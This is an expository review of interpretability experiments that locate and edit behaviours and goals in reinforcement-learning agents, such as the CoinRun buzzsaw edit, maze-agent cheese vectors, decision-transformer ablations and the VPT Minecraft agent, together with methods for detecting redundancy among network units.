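The averaging matters because the sensitivity at a single point can be misleading. Suppose the estimate falls by 0.4 as a buzzsaw detector's activation rises from 0 to 1, and then stays level. At an activation of 2, the sensitivity is zero, which suggests that the buzzsaw is irrelevant. Integrated gradients average the sensitivity over the path from 0 to 2. It is −0.4 over the first half and zero over the second, so the average is −0.2. Multiplying by the activation of 2 gives −0.4, the correct total.

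The researchers computed attributions for a few thousand images and summarized them with non-negative matrix factorization, a method that approximates a large table of numbers using a few recurring patterns. Each pattern was a direction in activation space. They labeled each direction by looking at the image patches that activated it most strongly. One direction responded to buzzsaws and another to enemies moving left. Each of these two directions was close to a single channel.

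This procedure ranked features by their effect on the agent's estimate of success, although the edit was meant to change its actions. An agent's actions don't always match its estimate of success, as Langosco and colleagues found with their own CoinRun agent. That mismatch was less of a risk here, because the researchers used the attributions only to choose a direction and then tested the edit on the agent's behaviour.

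### Editing the weights

The edit projected the buzzsaw direction v out of the layer's activations. The researchers could have applied the projection matrix P at every step of play, but they built it into the next layer's weights instead. That layer looks at a 5 × 5 block of positions and has a matrix of weights K for each one. If h is the vector of activations at a position, the layer computes hᵀK. Replacing K with PK gives

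hᵀ(PK) = (Ph)ᵀK,

because P is symmetric. The new weights therefore do exactly what the old ones would do after someone had removed v from the activations.

Since v lay close to one channel, the edit roughly amounted to cutting that channel's connections to the next layer. These connections make up 5 × 5 × 32 = 800 of the layer's 25,600 weights. The result was an ordinary network that needed no further intervention while it played.

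The researchers made a separate edit for enemies moving left and tested each agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that each agent failed, by cause.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Multiple or other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw edit | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy edit | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
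| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The buzzsaw edit made failures at buzzsaws more than 30 times as common. Failures from all other causes fell from 36 levels to 29, and the edit had no statistically measurable effect on the agent's other abilities. An agent that dies at a buzzsaw can't die at an enemy later in the level, so these counts may miss a little damage, but the agent died at buzzsaws in too few levels for this to matter much. A bigger limitation is that counting failures misses any levels that the edited agent completed more slowly or clumsily.

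### The control with invisible buzzsaws

Without the last row of the table, it would be hard to say how well the edit worked, because even an agent that can't see buzzsaws will miss many of them by luck. The edit raised the share of levels in which the agent hit a buzzsaw from 0.37% to 12.76%, so the edited agent still got past the buzzsaws in more than 87% of levels. Those figures alone don't show whether it had almost completely lost its response to buzzsaws or still saw most of them.

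Making the buzzsaws invisible shows how much luck can do. The original agent then failed at buzzsaws in 32.20% of levels, so the share of blindness that the edit achieved was

(12.76 − 0.37) / (32.20 − 0.37) = 12.39 / 31.83 ≈ 39%.

With 10,000 levels per condition, the sampling error in this figure is about two percentage points either way. But the figure is based on failed levels, and a level can contain several buzzsaws. If there are many encounters per level and each carries the same independent risk, the share of blindness per encounter is closer to 35%.

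The researchers briefly tried repeating the edit to remove more of the response. By the same measure, they could not make the agent more than about 50% blind to buzzsaws without affecting its other abilities. They concluded that the network had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

The control narrows down what those other ways could be. When the buzzsaws were invisible, the agent could still see the rest of the level, including any platforms or gaps that tend to occur near buzzsaws. Those clues were available in both conditions, so they can't explain why the edited agent did better. It must still have been using something in the buzzsaws' own appearance. Because the network had no connections that skipped the third layer, this information must have reached the later layers through that layer's remaining activity.

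The researchers had already found one candidate when they grouped the third layer's activations instead of attributions. They labelled one direction "buzzsaw obstacle" and another "buzzsaw obstacle or platform". Projecting out the first would leave the second largely intact if the two lie in different channels. Removing the second as well might make the agent misjudge platforms. This would be consistent with the damage that limited the repeated edits, although the researchers did not report it as the cause.

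### The edit for enemies

The edit for left-moving enemies was less specific. Failures at those enemies rose from 0.16% to 4.69%, but failures at enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%. Barez and colleagues' measure of specificity is about 0.84 for this edit and 0.99 for the buzzsaw edit.

One possible explanation is that the agent became worse at detecting right-moving enemies. Another is that enemies in CoinRun can change direction, as the researchers noted. An agent may fail to notice an enemy moving left, stay in its path and collide with it just after it turns round. This would count as a failure to avoid a right-moving enemy, even though the agent could still detect such enemies.

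Two tests could separate these explanations. A researcher could stop enemies from turning and see whether the extra failures disappear, or hide left-moving enemies from the original agent and count how often it then hits right-moving ones. The second test is also needed to tell whether 4.69% represents most of the possible blindness to left-moving enemies or only a small part of it.

The two edits also serve as controls for each other. Each removed one direction from the same layer, but one mainly increased failures at buzzsaws and the other mainly increased failures at enemies. General damage to the layer would not produce this pattern. Comparing the two edits therefore gives stronger evidence against general damage than comparing either one with the removal of a random direction would.

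The location claim therefore has good support in the one trained network studied, where these directions contribute to avoiding their respective hazards in randomly generated CoinRun levels. The same experiment refutes the removal claim for buzzsaws, even in the levels tested, because the edited agent kept most of its response to them.

The edit may have removed the agent's perception of buzzsaws or only its aversion to them. Lost perception is the natural explanation, since the researchers chose a layer that locates objects and describe the edit as making the agent "blind" to buzzsaws. The agent's estimate of its success could help distinguish the two. In one case, the unedited network mistook the agent's own crouching figure for a buzzsaw, and the estimate dropped from 94% to 85% for a single step. If the edited agent's estimate still fell when a buzzsaw appeared, at least part of the network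 would still be detecting the buzzsaw and treating it as a danger.

### Removing a protective response

Avoiding buzzsaws keeps the agent alive, so the edit made it worse at the game and less safe. The experiment shows that researchers can target a particular response, but not that doing so can make an agent safer. Many kinds of damage will make an agent run into things, whereas correcting a bad tendency requires the agent to do something better in its place. The researchers listed as an open question whether editing could improve a model rather than only degrade it.

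Suppose avoiding buzzsaws had been the unwanted disposition. A safety team would want an agent that behaved as though buzzsaws were not there. Such an agent would fail about 32% of levels, but the edited agent failed fewer than 13%, so most of the disposition would have remained. A team that looked only at the 30-fold change in behaviour might have judged the edit successful.

The team would also need a control equivalent to the invisible buzzsaws. The researchers could make that control because they knew what triggered the response and could erase it from the image. A team studying a disposition with an unknown trigger would not know what to hide.

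### Cutting off an input

Gross and Spieker's method in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) is more similar to the invisible-buzzsaw control than to the edit. They disconnect one input from the network by setting all its outgoing weights to zero. The policy can no longer use that input, though it may still infer some of the same information from other inputs.

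They also avoid sampling error. Their program finds every state the agent could reach from the initial state under its policy, and the probability of each transition. A model checker, a program that verifies properties of such systems, then calculates the exact probability of an event such as a collision. In an obstacle-avoidance task, disconnecting an input labelled x reduced the probability of avoiding a collision from 0.68 to 0.25. In a taxi task, disconnecting one coordinate of the passenger's location left the probability of completing two jobs at 1.

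These results show that the agent depends on an input, but they don't identify the internal units that process it. The method requires a complete model of the environment, a policy without memory and a manageable number of states. Where those conditions hold, as they may in a small gridworld, a researcher could also use the method to measure the exact effect of an internal edit.

### A decision transformer that avoids obstacles

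After the CoinRun edit, the agent still had other ways of detecting the same hazard. The problem was different in a much smaller network, where the part responsible for a behaviour depended on the direction from which the agent approached.

*Decision Transformer Interpretability* (Joseph Bloom and Paul Colognese, 2023) studied an agent built as a decision transformer. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design, which treats reinforcement learning as sequence prediction. The network trains on recordings of agents at work, each labelled with the reward still to come, and learns which action usually follows. At run time the user specifies a reward, and the network chooses actions typical of agents that earned it. The agent is therefore competent when the user asks for a high reward and fails when the user asks for a low one.

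Bloom ran the experiments in a gridworld where the agent can turn left, turn right or step forward. The agent earns a reward for reaching a green goal square, and the episode ends with a reward of −1 if it hits a wall or one of several randomly moving obstacles. It was trained on recordings of another agent learning the task, so the data included both successes and failures.

The decision transformer had one layer, with an MLP and two attention heads, head 0 and head 1. It avoided walls whatever reward the user requested. When the requested reward was 0.9, it also avoided obstacles and went to the goal. At 0, it avoided obstacles and the goal, since reaching either would end the episode with the wrong reward. At −1, it still avoided the goal but no longer avoided obstacles.

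Bloom then ablated the two heads and the MLP one at a time, replacing each one's output with its mean. Bloom illustrated each ablation's effect with one situation.

| Component ablated | Situation | Requested reward | Probability of stepping forward, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | Goal ahead, approached from above | −1 | About 0 | 0.48 |
| Head 1 | Obstacle ahead | 0.9 | About 0 | 0.90 |
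| MLP | Goal ahead, approached from the left | −1 | About 0 | 0.88 |

Zero ablation gave similar results, so the results are less likely to depend on the replacement value. The effects of ablating head 1 and the MLP are very large, but the effect of ablating head 0 is weaker than it first appears. An agent choosing at random among three actions would step forward with probability 0.33, and the agent with head 0 ablated does so with probability 0.48. It no longer strongly avoids entering the goal, but it only moderately prefers to enter.

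### How the obstacle response works

The network was simple enough for Bloom to check the ablations against its weights. He had removed several nonlinear steps, so the network's preference for stepping forward over turning right was a sum of contributions from its parts:

score(forward) − score(right) = Σ oᵢ · (w_forward − w_right),

where oᵢ is the output of part i, and the two w vectors convert outputs into scores for the actions.

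The agent's observation gave every square an object number and a colour number. Bloom calculated that the square directly ahead contributed about 0.27 times its object number minus 0.742 times its colour number, before any contribution from the heads or the MLP. An empty square, numbered 1 and 0, contributed 0.27. A wall, numbered 2 and 5, contributed −3.17, an obstacle 0.14 and the goal 1.42. The input weights alone therefore weighed strongly against walking into walls but slightly favoured walking into obstacles, so a later part of the network had to stop the agent from hitting obstacles.

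Head 1 did so by changing which information it used. When the square ahead was empty, it could use the requested reward, which encouraged stepping forward if the reward was high. When something was in the way, it used the observation instead, which lowered the score for stepping forward. The ablation and the weights are different kinds of evidence for the same location claim, and together they support it better than either would alone.

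The weights also show that "obstacle avoidance" is too narrow a label for head 1. For the square ahead, its weights on the forward score were −0.864 for the object number and 0.168 for the colour number. If the head drew only on the observation, these two weights would contribute about −4.8 for an obstacle and about −6.7 for the goal, discouraging the agent from entering the goal even more than from hitting an obstacle. At a high requested reward, other contributions must outweigh this for the agent to reach the goal.

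Some of this arrangement results from an awkward input encoding. The obstacle's object number was 6 and the goal's was 8, so the network received similar values for the two, and early versions of the agent avoided the goal as well as the obstacles. Bloom later repeated the work with a better encoding and reported mostly similar results that were a little easier to interpret.

### Limits of the location and removal claims

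Bloom found that head 0 held the agent back from the goal when it approached from above, but not when it approached from the left, where the MLP mattered instead. A researcher who tested only the approach from above might conclude that head 0 was responsible for goal avoidance and that ablating it had removed the behaviour. The location claim would be true only for that approach, and the removal claim would be false if it covered both.

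The network may have learned separate rules because the goal was always in the same corner, so the nearby walls looked consistently different depending on whether the agent approached from above or from the left. Bloom suggests that such regularities gave the network many ways to recognize its situation and made its behaviour harder to explain.

Ablating both head 0 and the MLP might remove goal avoidance from either side, but it could easily cause other problems. The MLP also amplified the effect of head 1, so removing the MLP could weaken obstacle avoidance. For the same reason, ablating a head removes more than that head's own contribution. When Bloom ablated either head, the MLP's opposition to stepping forward weakened too.

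Bloom described the results as a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence. The examples show the probability of one action in one situation, not how often an ablated agent would hit an obstacle over a full episode. A stronger test would run many episodes for every combination of ablated component, requested reward and direction of approach, and record all three kinds of avoidance in each episode. With only three components to ablate, this would take little compute.

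The study's design also favoured clean results. Bloom adjusted the training settings to make the network as interpretable as possible, and kept training long after its performance had stopped improving, hoping it would settle on a simple solution. He suspects that many capable models lack such neat internal structure. He says that success with a one-layer model with three actions is only weak evidence about more complicated decision transformers.

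Alexander Turner, who was then supervising research on the cheese-seeking maze agent, commented that the ablations looked surprisingly clear-cut. He already believed that reinforcement learning produces behaviours that switch on in particular contexts, but he had not expected those behaviours to be so localized. Bloom replied that he had not expected this either, though it was easy to think of reasons for it afterwards. He suggested measuring the degree of localization more precisely and saw no strong reason to expect the same result in larger models.

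### A larger decision transformer

Bloom's next network, MemoryDT, had three layers with eight heads each and could use several earlier observations. Its task was to look at an object, either a key or a ball, then walk down a corridor and turn towards the matching object. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* (Bloom, 2023) reports some promising leads but no well-understood mechanism. At that stage, behaviours had not been assigned to components as neatly as in the earlier network, even though MemoryDT was still tiny by the standards of language models.

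A second study of the network, *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (2023), did find a direction that distinguished a key from a ball when either was the instruction. Many of the network's input vectors contained this direction to some degree, because the agent could see the instruction from several positions. Cutting off the input for one position would therefore leave the same information available from the others.

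To test the direction, the researchers added decoy objects to the agent's first observation and measured how far its preference between left and right shifted. Like the CoinRun researchers, they used a control to show what a complete effect would look like. They replaced the key with a ball, or the ball with a key. On a scale where that replacement scored 1 and the original observation scored 0, two decoys mostly scored between 0.8 and 0.9. Single decoys were much less predictable. In the same version of the task, they scored 0.43 in one position and 0.03 in another.

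Changing the direction itself inside the network affected the agent's preferences in much the same way as the decoys had. This supports the claim that the decoys worked through that direction. But in one arrangement of the objects, with a high requested reward, reversing the direction did not reverse the agent's choice.

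## Removing an agent's goal

The CoinRun edit made an agent worse at something its designers wanted. A maze-solving agent is a better test of whether researchers can remove an unwanted goal, because it had learned to pursue both the cheese, which its designers intended, and the top-right corner, which they did not. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found channels that track the cheese, and they greatly weakened the agent's pursuit of it, but they tried and failed to weaken its pursuit of the corner.

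### Two goals in one network

Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent as another example of goal misgeneralization. Its policy network has 3.5 million parameters, 15 convolutional layers and no memory. At each step, the network receives a 64 × 64 pixel image of the whole maze, and the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays still. Training lasted 200 million steps in 100,000 generated mazes, with the cheese always in the 5 × 5 block at the top right. When Mini and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead.

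To study this choice, Mini and colleagues used mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. The mazes have no loops, so only one direct path leads from the start to any other square. If the cheese lies on the way to the corner, there is no decision square, and an agent that reaches the cheese could have been pursuing either goal. They began with 10,000 random mazes and dropped those without a decision square and those with cheese in the training region, which left 5,239.

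The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression using three features of the maze was right 82.4% of the time, making about 38% fewer errors. The features were the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those two squares. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese as any of these distances grew. Removing the distance from the cheese to the corner reduced accuracy the most, to 75.9%, while removing either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point.

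Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. They also suggest that cheese attracts the agent more when it looks close in the image, since an agent concerned only with collecting its reward quickly would count steps and ignore straight-line distance. The evidence for this suggestion is weaker. When they repeated the regression on 13 networks, each trained with a different size of cheese region, straight-line distance from the decision square had no effect in three and the opposite effect in one.

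"Cheese" and "corner" are also incomplete descriptions of what the agent pursues. In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, an earlier forum post about the same project, Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) admit that they had dismissed as exceptions the mazes where the agent went to neither. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) considered whether an agent of this kind might simply prefer moving up. In a maze without cheese, the agent moved up with probability above 80%. But in a maze where the way to the corner began with a step to the left, it went left with probability 96%. This is evidence against a simple preference for moving up, though it comes from only one maze.

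### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues searched for the cheese goal in a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. They moved the cheese around a maze, looked at every channel, and found 11 whose positive activations moved with it. Because they chose the channels by eye, they may have missed others that represent the cheese less visibly.

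They tested these 11 channels by resampling, replacing their activations with those from a second maze and leaving the other 117 channels alone. If the 11 channels carry only the cheese's position, activations from a maze with cheese in the same place should not change the agent's behavior. Activations from a maze with cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese had moved.

Across 200 mazes, replacing the channels' activations with those from a maze with a different cheese position changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases. When the cheese position was the same in both mazes, the replacement changed the action in 11% of cases. A change in the cheese's apparent position can't explain that 11%, so either the channels also carry something else that later layers use, such as information about walls, or combining activations from two mazes disrupted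 the network. In either case, ablating these channels would do more than remove the cheese's position.

The 60% of cases in which a different cheese position made no difference are harder to interpret. The new position might lie along the same path from the decision square, or the agent might head for the corner in both cases. Other channels might also carry the true position. To find out, a researcher could move the cheese itself in the original mazes and count how often the action changes. If it changed in about 40% of cases, the 11 channels would probably account for nearly all of the cheese's influence, but if it changed in 80%, they would account for about half at most. This control would serve the same purpose as the invisible buzzsaws in CoinRun.

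Mini and colleagues did compare the 11 channels with 11 random ones, using a different measure. They calculated the average change in the agent's action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes.

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese made a clear difference only for the cheese-tracking channels. But resampling them still had about 70% of its effect when the cheese was in the same place. These results were somewhat weaker than Turner had expected. Turner and colleagues suggest that they had probably picked channels with a large influence on behaviour in general, and that the average hides large changes at a few important squares. The bigger contrast at decision squares supports the second suggestion. The location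 claim is therefore fairly well supported, although "cheese channels" is too narrow a label.

Resampling replaces one signal with another, so it doesn't show what the agent would do without the channels. The researchers came closest to testing this when Grietzer set a single channel, channel 55, to zero and inspected the agent's behaviour in dozens of mazes. Cheese-seeking became slightly but reliably weaker, with no other visible effect. A small effect is unsurprising when ten other channels still track the cheese. The direct test would be to zero all 11 channels and count how often the agent still reaches the cheese, but neither the paper nor the post reports it.

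### Steering the agent to a chosen square

The researchers also used the channels to send the agent to squares without cheese. They set one activation in channel 55 to 5.5, at the grid point for the chosen square. Real cheese usually produces a value of about 0.6. The agent often went to the chosen square, although it sometimes ignored the false signal, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

To measure this, they took the cheese out of the maze and calculated

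P = [π(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × … × π(aₜ|sₜ)]^(1/t),

where t is the number of steps on the direct path to the target and π(aᵢ|sᵢ) is the probability of the correct move at step i. P is therefore a kind of average probability per step, which makes long and short paths comparable. On 13 × 13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. The gap is larger than it looks. With a constant probability of 0.647 per step, the agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move 1.3% of the time. With 0.695, it would do so 2.6% of the time.

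Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms outside the 11 channels. This is plausible, but the false signal may also have been a poor imitation of cheese. They changed one activation in each channel and used the same value for all 11, whereas real cheese may activate a patch in each channel, with a strength that varies between channels. A fairer test would be to copy the 11 channels' activations from a maze with cheese on the target square. If the agent still responded less than it does to real cheese, the missing influence would have to come from elsewhere in the network.

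All these methods worked less well the further the target was from the path to the top-right corner. The steering evidently did not remove the agent's attraction to the corner.

### Subtracting the cheese vector

The strongest effect on cheese-seeking came from a method that didn't use the 11 channels specifically. With the mouse at the start of a maze, the researchers recorded the layer's activations with the cheese present and again with it absent. The difference is the cheese vector:

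v = A(maze with cheese) − A(same maze without cheese).

The vector v has 32,768 entries, one for each activation in the layer. The researchers subtracted v from the layer's activations h at every step as the agent moved through the maze. At the starting square, this gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese, so the agent has to behave as if there were none. The experiment is informative because they subtracted the same vector at the other squares the agent visited, where the result isn't guaranteed.

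Across 100 mazes, the median probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. When random numbers of similar size were added to the activations instead, the agent moved incoherently, so the cheese vector's effect was not just general damage.

The intervention subtracted a vector v without removing any units, so all 128 channels kept working. Subtraction shifts the signals for mazes with and without cheese by the same fixed amount. Unlike projection, it therefore preserves their difference along v, and the later layers can still distinguish the two.

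Grietzer proposed that subtracting the cheese vector hides the cheese at one location. In support of this, a cheese vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. In some mazes, the agent also moved almost exactly as it did when the researchers removed the cheese, though in others its behaviour differed. The proposal also explains why adding the vector didn't affect cheese-seeking. If the agent can already see the cheese, a stronger signal that it is there may make no difference.

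If Grietzer is right, the agent stopped perceiving one piece of cheese but kept its goal of reaching cheese. If someone moved the cheese several squares and kept using the old vector, we would expect the agent to pursue it again. The claim that the goal was removed would then hold only for mazes with cheese near the original location.

One reader of the forum post similarly asked why the researchers called channel 55 part of the agent's motivation when it might encode a belief about where the cheese is. Someone replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" is shorthand for the part of the computation that attracts the agent to wherever the cheese seems to be. On that definition, changing the apparent location changes the motivation. Steering should have the same effects under either description, but the distinction between perception and goal still matters for removal.

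The result did replicate. Turner predicted with 80% confidence that the cheese vector would work on at least 7 of the 14 other maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. He reports that it worked on every network that went out of its way for cheese, although the results were ambiguous for one and less clean for another. This shows that the first network was not a fluke, but it is little evidence about other kinds of agent, because the networks share an architecture and a task.

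### The corner goal

Computing a vector for the corner was harder, because researchers can't remove the top-right corner from a maze. Grietzer had noticed that the agent was more drawn to the top right when an open path led there. Turner therefore opened such a path in a maze, recorded the activations with the mouse at the start, and subtracted the activations for the original maze to get the top-right vector.

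Adding the top-right vector drew the agent into the corner, even in mazes where it had stopped short. A vector from one maze often worked in others, though a vector from a small maze sent the agent to the middle of a large maze. Adding the top-right vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects. But subtracting the top-right vector did not make the agent less likely to go to the corner, and Turner says he doesn't know why.

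| Intervention | Goal | Effect on the agent's pursuit of it |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Cheese (intended) | Much weaker |
| Add the cheese vector | Cheese (intended) | No change |
| Add the top-right vector | Corner (unintended) | Stronger |
| Subtract the top-right vector | Corner (unintended) | No change |

Making the agent safer would mean weakening its unintended goal of reaching the corner, but neither vector did this. The one subtraction that worked suppressed the intended goal instead, which made the agent more likely to head for the corner. The experiments show that simple changes to activations can strongly influence which goal an agent pursues, but they provide no example of removing a misgeneralized goal.

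The way the researchers constructed the vectors may explain the asymmetry. Each vector is the difference between the activations in two mazes, so it captures only what differs between them. For the corner vector, that difference was an open path to the corner, so the vector may represent the open path and not the attraction to the corner. Subtracting it in a maze where the path is already closed might change nothing, just as adding the cheese vector changes nothing when the cheese is already in view. If this is right, subtracting the corner vector in a maze with an open path should reduce corner-seeking to its usual level, but no lower. The usual attraction might be built into the weights and operate in every maze, so that it cancels out of any such comparison.

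A later study of the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), examined the last convolutional layer. Many of its channels could be clearly interpreted as instructions to go up, down, left or right. Following these instructions led to the cheese when it was in the training region, but they often indicated the path to the top right when the cheese was elsewhere. The study also describes components that sometimes push the agent towards the cheese and sometimes towards the corner, with the agent going in the direction with the larger total push.

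The study suggests that the misgeneralization may be located in channels that become unreliable in unfamiliar mazes, but finding it there would not necessarily make it removable. A channel that means "go up" serves whichever goal lies above the mouse, so disabling it would interfere with reaching the cheese as well as the corner. A better target would be the earlier computation that determines which goal controls these channels, if the network has a separate part for that.

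### The Heist agent

Later researchers extended the maze work to Heist, a game in which the agent collects a blue key, a green key and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. They trained a network with five convolutional layers, then tested it in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one of the four objects in each arm. The agent could go straight to any of them, but it collected the blue key first 93% of the time.

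In the first convolutional layer, some channels specialized in particular objects, including five that each detected the blue key with more than 90% accuracy. In later layers, individual channels responded to all four objects, at different average levels. To check whether these mixed responses contained separate signals, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders on two of the later layers. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a layer's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each of these features also responded to several objects.

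Adding the same number to every activation in a layer was enough to redirect the agent. With an offset of 4.8 in one layer, it collected the green key first 94% of the time, and with an offset of −5.8, it collected the red key first 52% of the time. Activations in this network tend to rise as the agent collects objects, so a positive offset may imitate a later stage of the game, when the green key comes next. The researchers are unsure why a negative offset favours the red key.

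They also ran an experiment closer to ablation. Strongly negative activations marked regions the agent still had to visit. When the researchers set the activations to zero in three arms of the maze, the agent always went to the remaining arm, even though all paths were still open. Editing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough. Most of their successful single-point edits needed values far outside the normal range for these activations. Zero is within that range, so this result is less likely to be an artefact.

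The experiment located a signal that the agent needs and tested the effect of removing it, but the signal concerned places rather than objects. When the researchers shuffled the objects, the agent avoided the zeroed arms regardless of what was in them. An agent that avoids the left arm may still prefer blue keys everywhere else. Ablating the later-layer channels that respond to the blue key would probably also affect the agent's pursuit of the other keys and the gem, because the objects share channels in those layers. Disabling the first layer's blue-key detectors might be more selective, but it would target the agent's perception of the key rather than its preference for it.

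### The Minecraft agent VPT

VPT, an agent that plays Minecraft, has 250 million parameters, about 70 times as many as the maze network. It learned from 70,000 hours of video of people playing the game, then through reinforcement learning to make a diamond pickaxe. It usually begins by chopping down a tree. In *Interpretability in Action*, Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024) placed a villager in brown clothes under some leaves and made him stand still. The agent punched him to death in about 30% of episodes.

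Jucys and colleagues call the agent's attack on a villager goal misgeneralization, and explain that the agent mistakes the villager for a tree trunk. If so, the agent is pursuing a goal its developers wanted, chopping trees, and the error is in its perception. The agent may have no goal of attacking villagers that ablation could find or remove.

They did look for units that influence the attack. They recorded one episode of 300 frames and replayed it to the network, zeroing each of 8,192 attention outputs in turn on every frame. Single ablations had a noticeable effect only when the agent was uncertain whether to attack, not when its probability of attacking was close to 0% or 100%.

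However, the measure Jucys and colleagues used may hide real contributions. Suppose the network attacks with a probability of 99.99%, and an ablation reduces its score for attacking, relative to not attacking, by 2. The probability falls only to about 99.93%. They got nearly the same pattern with log probabilities, but these also barely change when an action is almost certain. Comparing the scores would show whether many units each contribute a little to a confident attack. In earlier work, four members of the team mean-ablated whole attention heads one at a time. One of these ablations considerably changed the agent's score for attacking but did not impair its ability to complete its task.

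Jucys and colleagues didn't test whether ablation would stop the agent from killing villagers over full episodes. They estimate that each ablation would need hundreds or thousands of episodes because the agent's actions are random, and that each episode would take about 15 minutes of processor time. At that rate, a thousand episodes would take 250 hours.

A simpler fix blocked every attack to which the network gave a probability below 99%. In a preliminary test, the agent left the villager alone, chopped a tree and made a wooden pickaxe, but then got stuck trying to dig through grass. The fix filtered the agent's actions without changing its network, and it would not have supported a removal claim anyway because the agent lost an ability it needed.

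### Goals and training history

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated why the maze agents preferred a yellow gem to a red line after training on a yellow line. They trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified maze and concluded that the agents had learned to detect their target through one of the image's colour channels, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. The apparent preference for a colour therefore came from how the agent detected its target. Units found in one such agent may have no counterpart in another with the same training, so researchers have to repeat the search for each agent.

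Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens to a goal when training moves on to another one. They trained 298 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Some agents had a single goal throughout training, while others had a different goal in each of two stages. Brown and Young then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

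They gave each object a score for each agent, so that the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score(B) − score(A))).

For the 108 agents trained without distracting objects, scores fitted to three quarters of the object pairs predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even though training never required them to choose between two objects. Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour. The agents also still favoured features of their first goal after training on the second.

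Brown and Young explain this persistence with a model in which each feature has a value. In its simplest form, an object's score is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on an object changes the values from w to

w′ = w + [(T − φ·w) / ‖φ‖²] φ,

where T is the score that training aims for and φ has a 1 for each of the object's features and a 0 for every other feature. Training therefore changes only the values of features that the object has.

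Suppose T is 4 and all values start at zero. Training on a red cross raises "red" and "cross" to 2 each. If the agent then trains on a black ring, "black" and "ring" also rise to 2, while "red" and "cross" stay at 2, so the agent values both goals equally. If the second goal is a red ring instead, it already scores 2 because it is red, so training adds only 1 to each of its features. "Red" rises to 3 and "ring" to 1. A red cross now scores 5 and a red ring 4, so the agent still prefers its old goal.

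In the full model, some features can gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can affect the value of another. This model predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives did, although a version that ignored the order of the training stages did almost as well. Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so they could not measure how much agents with the same training differ.

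They inferred these values entirely from behaviour. They did not locate units that represent the values or test whether removing them would remove a goal. Their agents would suit such a test because the researcher knows which goal came first and can measure its strength before and after an ablation. A successful edit would lower the agent's scores for objects that share features with the old goal without reducing its ability to reach the new one.

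## Testing for redundancy and compensation

A behaviour can survive an ablation through redundancy, where another unit does the same job, or through compensation, where the remaining units contribute differently once the ablated unit is gone. Ablating one unit at a time can miss both. Either could explain the CoinRun agent's partial blindness to buzzsaws and the cheese-seeking that the maze agent's 11 known channels don't seem to account for.

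### Two channels, one behaviour

Suppose two channels, A and B, influence whether a mouse goes to the dish. In one mouse, either channel is enough, while another mouse needs both. The table gives the share of mazes in which each mouse reaches the dish, with the rest of its network intact.

| Channels left intact | Either channel suffices | Both channels needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
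| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| *Leave-one-out score of each channel* | 0 | 1 |
| *Shapley value of each channel* | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A channel's leave-one-out score is the drop in behaviour when a researcher removes only that channel. In the first mouse both scores are 0, so a researcher who ablated the channels one at a time would conclude that neither matters, even though removing both abolishes the behaviour. In the second mouse both scores are 1, so they add up to twice the total behaviour.

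The Shapley value, which the iSEE study used to divide the credit for a prediction, avoids both errors. A researcher can also apply it to behaviour, by actually ablating units in combination. The value of unit i is then the average of

V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)

over every order in which one could restore the units to a network that has lost them all. S is the set restored before i, and V(S) is the agent's score when only the units in S are intact. In the first mouse, whichever channel comes back first adds 1 and the other adds 0. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so each has a value of 0.5. In the second mouse the channel that comes back last adds 1, and the values are again 0.5.

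So the Shapley value finds the channels that single ablations missed, but it can't tell the two mice apart. Anyone planning an edit needs to, because the first mouse loses the behaviour only if both channels go, whereas removing either is enough in the second. An interaction score separates them:

I = V(A and B) − V(A) − V(B) + V(neither).

It is −1 for the first mouse, which indicates redundancy, and +1 for the second.

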